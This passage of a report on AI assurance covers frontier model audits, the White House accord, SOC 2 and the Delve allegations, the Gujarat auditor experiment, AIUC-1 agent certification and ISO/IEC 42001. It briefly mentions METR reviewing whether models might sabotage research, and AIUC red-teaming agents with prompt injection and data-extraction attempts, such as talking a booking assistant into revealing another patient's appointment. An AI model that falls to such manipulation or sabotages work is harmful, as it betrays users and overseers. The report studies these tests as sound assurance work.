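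Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the company's records were complete and unaltered, that the model under test was the one in use, and that no other model was running elsewhere. That requires tamper-proof records and ways to verify what a data centre is computing without exposing secrets that a rival or a spy could steal. METR could not confirm Anthropic's computing estimates in 2025, even though the company was cooperating. There are also too few auditors. Three people working for six days with a team of unreliable AI agents could not have monitored OpenAI permanently.

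An honest mistake can look much like deception from outside. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure was apparently an honest mistake, and METR learned of it only because Anthropic rechecked and reported the error. A Level 3 auditor would have to find such an error without being told.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

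In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports the first dates in the federal task force's timetable. The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The safety teams will look after internal controls, meaning a company's own rules and checks. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

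The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an audit checks something against stated criteria. A company could use that month to agree on the scope and arrange secure access. It could also settle on a narrow scope that suits it before anyone has specified what the auditor should examine.

A bigger gap is that the accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. That claim may well be fair for Transluce, which takes no fee and will list the requests that OpenAI refuses, but it is much more doubtful for Goodfire's work. Without a definition, a signatory could also hire a consultancy that earns far more from advising it than from auditing it.

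After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and made them rotate the partner in charge. AI companies are writing their own rules on auditor independence. Anthropic has tests of equity and dependence, OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and each company can revise its rules at any time.

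### An auditor of auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would play a similar role for frontier AI.

The case for an "auditor of auditors" is that audits are credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying them. An investor or a clinic cannot tell a careful audit from a lenient one by reading it, and a developer that picks its own auditor has a reason to prefer the lenient one. If careful auditors charge more and lose clients, they leave the market, as sellers of good used cars do in Akerlof's example. An overseer with access to the confidential working papers could tell careful audits from lenient ones without publishing secrets. It could also compare auditors across companies, which confidentiality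 agreements now make difficult.

Some organisations that argue for deeper audits would also carry them out. Apollo Research argues that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators, has a team embedded at OpenAI, and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce charges OpenAI nothing, but hopes its pilot will lead to a larger programme of embedding its staff in AI companies. It will document its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These interests don't make the organisations' arguments wrong, and auditors know best what access they lack. But evaluators benefit when companies have to admit them, so a committee drafting a standard for their work needs some members who don't earn a living from audits.

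Sceptics have several good points. The methods are immature, as METR's doubts about its own October review show, and a licensing body might make today's tests a lasting requirement. Few people can audit a frontier model, so the body would probably have to recruit from the auditors and laboratories it oversees. Official approval could also reassure the public more than the evidence justifies.

David Sacks has made a more political objection. In October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that would entrench it and hurt start-ups. He was attacking Anthropic's approach to regulation in general, but the argument also applies to audits. Anthropic can provide desks for six METR employees and lawyers to negotiate their terms, while a start-up with 20 staff would struggle to do so. If a licence depended on such an audit, the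 largest companies would be shielded from competitors.

This argument is strong against imposing frontier audits on small firms, but much weaker against overseeing the auditors of the six signatories, which are among the richest companies in the world. An overseer could start with modest powers, such as publishing a register of auditors' conflicts of interest and inspecting a sample of their work. These powers would leave the choice of tests open while the methods improve. They would not address the worry about recruitment, which only a larger supply of trained auditors can resolve.

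### What the law asks of developers

Unlike the accord, the European Union and California have binding rules for frontier developers, though neither has anything like a full financial audit.

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds a requirement for independent outside evaluation. It allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

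California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an audit, so a company can lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

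| | White House accord | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes, though the code of practice is voluntary | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Auditor by 31 December 2026 | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Disclosure of any outside evaluation |
| Who it covers | Six signatories | Makers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 calculations | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with the main duties on the largest |

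### Where the vendor falls outside

The company that sells booking assistants to clinics meets none of these conditions. It did not sign the accord, and it is far below California's threshold because it writes instructions for a laboratory's model and does no training. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model can count as the maker of a new one, but as a rough rule only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The AI Act has other rules for particular uses of AI, but its duties on frontier developers cover only the model.

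The audits also cover different risks from those that concern the clinic. METR considered whether Anthropic's models might sabotage research or help bring about a catastrophe. A model can pass that review and still give a caller with chest pain an appointment for next week. Some of the models under review, such as those OpenAI keeps for internal use, are not on sale.

A vendor could still truthfully advertise that its assistant runs on "an independently audited model". A clinic that sees this should ask which model version the auditor examined, what claim the auditor accepted, and whether anyone has examined the vendor's own instructions and calendar connection. To answer the last question, the clinic would need evidence about the product itself, such as an AIUC-1 certificate, or about the vendor's security, such as a SOC 2 report.

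## Security reports for AI start-ups: the allegations against Delve

Businesses that buy software ask vendors for a SOC 2 report more often than for any other evidence. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that helps other start-ups obtain the reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies the accusation, and nobody has proved it.

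### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an interview with the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki, explains that state law reserves this work for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). Pawlicki says the level of assurance is comparable to that of a financial statement audit. She also stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification, because two companies' reports can cover different things.

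A SOC 2 report can cover five sets of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the core, and the company chooses whether to add the others, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 Type II For Law Firms*. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and most buyers want a Type 2.

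Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to its software. For a Type 1 report, the auditor reads the rule and checks how the vendor has set up the approval system. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also take 25 of the 400 changes made in the past six months and check each for an approval. If 10% of the changes had no approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them only about 7% of the time.

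The company writes the description of its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion, the tests and the results. The allegations against Delve are mostly about who wrote the auditor's parts.

### What it leaves out about AI

A clean report on the clinic's booking assistant would mean that the vendor restricts access to its database and closes the accounts of people who leave, but not that the assistant recognises an urgent symptom. The usual tests also miss some security failures. If a caller talks the assistant into reading out another patient's appointment, no access control has failed, because the vendor gave the assistant permission to read the calendar.

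Processing integrity comes closest to covering accuracy, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and correctly. But the auditor tests the vendor's controls, so an auditor could confirm that staff review 50 bookings every week, as the vendor's policy requires, without working out how many bookings the assistant gets right.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and also developing something new for AI. It has published draft SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). A second draft deals with how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

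The AICPA's step aimed directly at AI is a certification for AI systems and agents, which it is developing with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose AIUC-1 standard vendors can pair with SOC 2. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA, whose members would earn fees from the work, argues that accountants are suited to it because of their credibility and skills. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but testing whether a model gives safe answers takes different skills from testing whether a company closes old accounts.

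### The allegations

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. Its software collects evidence of a company's security controls and prepares the paperwork for an audit. Delve raised $32 million in July 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners.

The accusations appeared on the newsletter platform Substack on 18 March 2026, according to Sherry, a reporter at the business magazine Inc. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for a Delve customer and comparing notes with people at several other customers. According to the post, Delve's platform let customers click to accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten default risks, and three invented incidents to serve as a security exercise. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve marked some employees as trained and background-checked when they had done nothing, and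 that a public page listing the company's security measures was complete before any work had begun.

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the tests and conclusions that the auditor should have written, and that audit firms signed them without checking. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related claim that controls passed despite missing evidence. DeepDelver's post says that over six months more than 99% of Delve's customers went through two firms, which it describes as Indian "certification mills" with little more than postal addresses in the United States.

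DeepDelver is anonymous and has an obvious grievance. DeepDelver also admits in the post that their own company adopted policies it knew to be false, then sent customers questionnaire answers based on them. This admission makes the account more believable, since few people invent a story that incriminates their employer, but it also gives DeepDelver a reason to put most of the blame on Delve.

### What the leaked files contain

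In late December 2025, hundreds of customers received an anonymous email about a Delve spreadsheet that anyone could open. The spreadsheet contained links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver later published copies and counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type 2.

DeepDelver counted 493 reports, out of 494, that contain the same stock sentence about security software. Another clumsy sentence also appears in 493, and a third, with a grammatical error, in 492. These counts are good evidence of a shared template, but they don't measure how much of the remaining text matches. The most widely repeated figure, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, goes further than these counts. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), for instance, says the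 reports differed only in logo, signature and customer name. After reading reports side by side, DeepDelver does claim more broadly that customers supplied only a signature, a short description, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

The Type 2 reports contain stronger evidence. DeepDelver found that all 259 gave the same reasons for not testing certain controls, including that no customer had left and that no significant change in key staff had occurred. The simplest explanation is that someone copied the text. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its three-month audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000. Even with a 99% chance each, it would be only 7%. These figures assume that the companies' results are independent.

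Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results while the spaces for the customer's description and signature were still empty. In other cases, someone had typed "sdf" or "g" into the spreadsheet in place of a company's details, and those letters appeared in the report. The one report without the stock sentence came from a company that had written its own detailed description of its security. According to DeepDelver, that report's tests and conclusions were still the same as those in the others.

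An auditor might innocently supply a template filled in with the expected results, do the tests, and then correct whatever turns out to be wrong. An unsigned draft can't rule that out, so DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that some customers had published, and found no changes in the text beyond the auditor's signature. If that holds across the whole set, the innocent explanation is hard to believe, because hundreds of sets of tests would all have to have turned up nothing to correct. The auditors' working papers, which record what they tested and when, could settle the question, but they are not public.

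### Delve's denial

Kaushik first responded in December, in an email that DeepDelver reproduces. He told customers that the warning was AI-generated and false, that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, and that their audit reports remained valid. After the Substack post, Delve answered point by point in *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditors' conclusions | Delve gives customers a draft to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only they issue final reports and opinions |
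| The auditors are certification mills behind front companies | Customers choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also use |
| Most reports come from one template | Platforms use fixed sets of controls based on common standards, so overlap is normal. Auditors provide the templates, and Delve does not prescribe final reports |
| Delve supplies fake evidence | Minutes, policies and forms are starting points, and customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and completing them |
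| The platform has little automation | Delve supports more than 120 automated integrations and subservices, not 14 |

Delve added that it had more than 1,700 customers and that such attacks are part of being in a competitive industry. In a second statement, Delve repeated that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports.

Kaushik apologised in a third statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing internal data and using it for a smear campaign built on invented claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. He said that DeepDelver dismisses Delve's AI while admitting that the AI answered 70% of a security questionnaire, and highlights one manual integration while ignoring more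 than 600 automated tests. He denied that Delve had stolen another start-up's software, saying that Delve had built on open-source code whose licence allows commercial use.

Both sides therefore agree on some of the facts. Kaushik calls the spreadsheet Delve's own, and Delve accepts that it produced draft reports and offered pre-written board minutes. They dispute whether auditors then did any real testing, whether Delve knew about it if they did not, and whether customers understood that they had to replace the sample text with accurate information. The closest Delve comes to explaining the ready-made test results is to say that auditors supply the templates. If Kaushik is right about the theft, it is strong evidence of DeepDelver's motives but does not change what the drafts contain.

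### What investors, customers and accountants did next

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Blasting News reports that Insight Partners took down an article praising Delve. Neither step proves the allegations, since investors can distance themselves from a company just to protect their own reputations.

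Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. It also said it had removed audit firms that did not meet its standards and stopped any automation that was involved in auditors' work. Some customers reassured their own buyers. Scape, for example, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a SOC 2 report is supposed to mean that buyers don't have to take a vendor's word for it.

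It is unclear whether any state accountancy board or court has acted on the allegations. Corporate Compliance Insights stressed in its analysis that the allegations remained unproven. State boards license CPAs, so they could investigate the people who signed the reports. Delve does not need an accounting licence to sell software.

The AICPA has tightened its checks on SOC 2 work without naming Delve. Under its peer review programme, one accounting firm inspects a sample of another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told reviewers in a May 2026 alert that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may need to compare several files, often about five. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early in each review of a firm that does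 SOC 2 work.

Comparing files makes a large difference, because copied text looks normal until someone puts two reports side by side. If a share *s* of a firm's reports come from one template, the chance that a random sample of five includes at least two of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^5 − 5*s*(1 − *s*)^4

This gives 81% when half the reports are copies and 26% when a fifth are. With one file, it is always zero. Pawlicki notes that some signatories may not be enrolled in peer review, or may not be CPAs at all. They would be breaking state law, but no peer reviewer would visit them.

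### Why a false report could pass

A start-up usually wants a SOC 2 report because a large customer won't sign a contract without one. Each week the audit takes delays the revenue from that contract. If the customer doesn't look closely at the report, the start-up makes the same sale whether the testing took 10 hours or 200.

Compliance platforms compete on price and speed. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. At $30 an hour, the penetration test alone would have cost $6,000, leaving nothing for the software or the two audits. According to DeepDelver, the customer received only an automated scan. Kaushik's statement does not discuss the price.

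An auditor who relies on a platform for customers has a reason to pass them, because the platform can send future customers elsewhere if too many fail. KPMG, which competes for audit work, cites undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence when auditors have business ties with the makers of SOC 2 tools. Low fees make the problem worse. DeepDelver says that a director of one audit firm offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000. At an assumed cost of $100 an hour, that pays for fewer than 20 hours across both. Lower wages or good software can make a low price possible, but testing controls still takes time.

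Finally, the buyer's procurement staff may need only a document to put in the file. DeepDelver says quite a few large companies never opened the report, while others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. Those deals stalled because the start-up had nothing genuine to show them. So buyers could detect the problem, but each one had to spend its own time checking. Because SOC 2 reports are confidential, a buyer that found something odd had no easy way to warn the next one.

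Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had conflicts of interest. A clinic can do some of this in an hour by looking up the signatory's licence with the state board, checking that the description is recognisably about the booking assistant, and reading the test results. It can then ask for one of the underlying documents, and has reason to ask for two if the report shows no problems and no staff departures.

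### The Gujarat experiment

Audited companies in this market choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The best evidence on the effect of removing it comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who reported to the regulator.

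The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fee that did not depend on the readings. Technicians repeated about a fifth of the measurements without warning the auditors which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

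Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

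The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate readings.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Some simple arithmetic suggests why repeat checks matter. Suppose an auditor saves $5,000 by skipping the tests, a repeat check would expose this, and exposure costs the auditor *L* in penalties and lost business. With a probability *p* of a check, skipping the tests pays unless

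*p* × *L* > $5,000

If 20% of audits are checked, a loss of $25,000 is enough to deter the auditor. If only 1% are checked, the loss has to exceed $500,000, which may be more than a small audit firm has.

### What carries over to AI audits

SOC 2 has the same conflict of interest as the old system in Gujarat, and its controls are fairly easy to recheck. A second auditor can examine the same 25 software changes and see whether the approvals exist. A platform, an insurer or a group of large buyers could pay for such checks on a random fifth of reports without waiting for a law. Delve's free repeat audits are a weaker check because Delve itself pays for them and its customers decide whether to take part.

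Assigning auditors at random is harder to arrange. Gujarat's plants had to be audited, so they could not avoid the new system. SOC 2 is voluntary, so a start-up that disliked its assigned auditor could buy a different certificate or find a less demanding platform. To prevent this, buyers would have to refuse reports from auditors the vendor had chosen, and a single clinic has no power to insist on that.

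Repeat checks on AI behaviour are also harder to interpret than repeat checks on smoke. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and the vendor may have changed the model between checks, so a mismatch would not prove that the first auditor cheated. The vendor would need to keep a copy of the tested version, and both auditors would need to run enough cases to allow for chance. Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a legal limit, whereas nobody has set a limit on how often a booking assistant may miss an urgent symptom.

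For frontier developers, the main obstacle is the shortage of qualified auditors. Assigning audits by lottery among a handful of organisations could give the work to one that lacks the right skills or also works for a competitor. Central payment and repeat checks depend less on a large pool of auditors, and the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could run both. That body would also need someone to act on the results, as the regulator in Gujarat could when a plant broke the limit.

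## Certifying an AI product: AIUC-1 and its alternatives

A SOC 2 report covers a vendor's security controls, while a product certificate can also cover how an AI product behaves. AIUC-1 is such a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

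AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the standard's 51 current requirements. AIUC filed it in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The requirements fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some call for documents, such as a plan for handling a security breach, and others for technical safeguards. Several call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months.

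### From scope to certificate

Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in IT audits, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. According to its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), most companies need four to eight weeks to get certified.

The vendor of the booking assistant would first have to set the scope of the certification, meaning which agent, tools and data it covers. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of discretion. The vendor might certify the assistant with its calendar but leave out the text-message service, and a clinic that saw only the certificate would not know the service had been left out.

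AIUC staff then compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements, and help the vendor fill the gaps. After that, AIUC attacks the agent by using prompt injection, trying to extract private data, and requesting actions the agent should refuse. It also looks for hallucinations, which are invented facts that a model presents as true.

The size of this test varies. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulated attacks, while KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture, an agent the firm built. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cautions that the larger figure counts many variants of the same attack, such as one injection in several languages. Mindgard sells testing software and has an interest in the subject, but the caution is fair, because testing a booking assistant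 with attacks on its calendar matters more than the total number of attacks.

Finally, an auditor chosen by the vendor examines the evidence, including production code, configuration and logs, and writes a report. AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.

AIUC helps the vendor repair its controls, tests the repaired product, and then decides whether it passes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. Desai, who runs Schellman, was writing about audits under the White House accord, but the point applies equally to AIUC, Schellman's partner. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling consultancy on those systems.

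### The evidence for one requirement

Two linked requirements, D003 and D004, show what a vendor has to produce. D003 requires the vendor to stop the agent from using its tools for unauthorised actions, and D004 requires the vendor to have outside experts test this every three months. AIUC's filing illustrates the evidence with an agent that might issue a refund it should not. The table applies the same items to the clinic's assistant.

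| Item | Evidence | What it might be for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and validate tools | The assistant can book, move and cancel, but cannot export the calendar |
| D003.2 | Limits on rate or transactions | No more than one cancellation per call |
| D003.3 | Records of tool use | A log of each cancellation and the caller who asked for it |
| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval of sensitive actions | A receptionist confirms any cancellation on someone else's behalf |
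| D004.1 | Report of an outside test | Results of attempts to cancel another patient's appointment |

The last item would fill the gap left by the laboratory's red team, because a tester would play the caller who claims to be a patient's wife. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an online copy of the requirement, the report must include the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. The requirement does not set a maximum failure rate, so two vendors could both satisfy D004 with quite different results, and a buyer needs the report to tell them apart.

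Other requirements fit the clinic less well. The standard gives healthcare advice as an example of an out-of-scope output that a vendor should prevent, so an assistant that ignores a caller's chest pain could do well on that test. Missed emergencies would come under a separate requirement for outside testing only if the vendor listed them among the assistant's risks. According to AIUC's filing, two safeguards that a clinic might take for granted are optional: flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review, and letting people step in while the agent is working.

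### Retests and new editions

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and revises the standard on the same schedule. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 edition changed dozens of requirements and added controls for agents that speak. Frequent revision keeps the tests current, but two valid certificates can be based on different editions, so the buyer should ask which edition a certificate uses.

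A quarter is still a long time between tests for a product that depends on someone else's model. Suppose the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, and the new model mishandles one call in 1,000. At 100 calls a day, that would affect about six callers before the next test. The standard partly covers this gap by requiring the vendor to test significant changes before release, but that is a first-party check. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess the affected controls when the model version changes. A clinic could require the same reassessment in its contract.

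It is unclear what happens when an agent fails a retest. Mindgard found no published repair procedure or grace period. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

### Who writes the rules and who earns from them

AIUC writes the standard with advice from a consortium of security executives, which grew from about 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 by August. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that is also a technical contributor, lists Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco among the others. The Alliance also lets certified companies display the certificate in its public registry.

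AIUC also approves the auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) reports that it received provisional accreditation in the summer, then carried out a "witness audit" of Cresta, a customer-service company, while AIUC watched. It received full accreditation in November. Observing a real audit is a sensible way to judge competence. Sensiba lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Coalfire among the other firms in the scheme.

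Vendors choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, which gives the auditors the same reason to be lenient as SOC 2 auditors have. AIUC earns money from both certification and insurance. Some participants have more than one role. KPMG had its own agent certified and joined the consortium, which AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". Fieldguide sells software to auditors. Its own agents are certified, and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies' agents (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*).

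None of these arrangements is secret, and a new standard has to recruit its experts from somewhere. But nobody outside the scheme checks AIUC. If its tests became too easy, the auditors would be in a weak position to object, because they depend on AIUC for accreditation.

### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reject the comparison. They argue that AIUC, unlike the rating agencies, has a reason to be strict because it loses money when an agent it certified causes an insured loss.

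ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, bought the first policy backed by AIUC-1. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million. The price and availability of a policy depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

The strength of the founders' argument depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies, and a licensed partner pays the claims (Beazley is one insurer named in this role). AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on keeping claims low.

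Let *F* be what AIUC earns by certifying a weak agent, *D* the extra claims it should expect if the agent is insured, *i* the chance that the vendor buys a policy, and *s* the share of losses that AIUC bears. Leniency pays if

*F* > *i* × *s* × *D*

As an invented example, suppose AIUC would earn $40,000 from certifying the agent before any losses, and the agent's weakness adds a 5% chance of a $1 million claim, so *D* is $50,000. If every certified vendor were insured and AIUC bore the whole loss, it would lose $10,000 on average by certifying the agent. If it bore only a tenth of the loss through its commission, it would earn $35,000 on average. If, in addition, only half of vendors bought a policy, it would earn $37,500 on average.

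This leaves out AIUC's reputation, which a large failure could ruin. It also leaves out the licensed insurer, which has much more money at stake and a good reason to examine AIUC's tests for itself. The founders' argument is strongest if insurers do that and can refuse to cover agents that AIUC has passed.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a stronger system than AIUC-1 for AI developers. The law would require them to carry liability insurance, and insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. AIUC-1 is voluntary, and a vendor can get the certificate without buying the insurance.

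Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent harm that never becomes a claim. If the assistant misses an urgent symptom and nobody traces the harm back to the call, the insurer pays nothing. The incentive therefore works better for wrongful refunds, which show up in the accounts, than for the medical failures a clinic should fear most.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in assurance, that banks should be free to use other frameworks, and that no certificate guarantees safety. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could cause "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own tests carry this risk, because a weakness they miss could be present in every agent it certifies.

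### Accountants join the scheme

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests. A vendor that already needs SOC 2 would probably pay less for one combined project than for two separate ones. The AICPA also brings a peer review programme and rules on independence, which AIUC-1 lacked.

Those rules apply to accountants, though. They would help if an auditor signed off on logs without reading them, as DeepDelver accuses Delve's auditors of doing with other evidence. It is unclear whether the AICPA will inspect AIUC's attacks on the agents or its decisions to issue certificates, which are the parts of the scheme that concern the agents' behaviour.

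### ISO/IEC 42001 and its chain of accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether the organisation follows the system in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

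Here, different bodies write the standard and approve the certifiers. ISO and IEC publish the criteria. A certifier such as BSI, the British standards company, audits the organisation. National bodies, such as UKAS in the UK and ANAB in the US, accredit the certifier. The organisation still chooses and pays its certifier, so the conflict of interest remains, but an outside body can withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

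Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what AI certifiers must be able to do. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 to make certifiers more competent and consistent. An auditor who can check a factory's quality records may not know what to ask about a language model. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so a buyer looking at an early certificate can ask whether the certifier has since met the newer standard.

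Accreditation for one scheme does not carry over to another. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits of operational controls for AIUC-1 and lists BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI. Those accreditations are decent evidence that BSI runs audits properly, but they don't cover its AIUC-1 work, for which AIUC is the accrediting body.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves product testing to the company, which is a weakness, but it helps when something changes. If the laboratory retires the model behind the booking assistant, a vendor with a working management system has someone responsible for the switch, a procedure for assessing it and a record of the decision. Test attacks on the old version of the assistant cannot show whether the vendor has any of these. Schellman is right to recommend the two certificates as complements, although it sells both and benefits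 from this advice.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore tried testing products without issuing certificates. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included customer-service chatbots and a hospital tool for summarising medical reports. Each pair worked out its own tests.

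The organisers published their lessons in May 2025. They found that the risks worth testing depend on the use, and that identifying them takes effort before testing begins. Suitable test data rarely existed, so the pairs had to create realistic and extreme cases themselves. Checking only the final answer was sometimes not enough, and testers learned more by examining the steps in between. For a booking assistant, that would mean checking what it looked up in the calendar as well as what it told the caller. Language models were useful for marking large numbers of answers, but only after people had compared the models' marks with their own.

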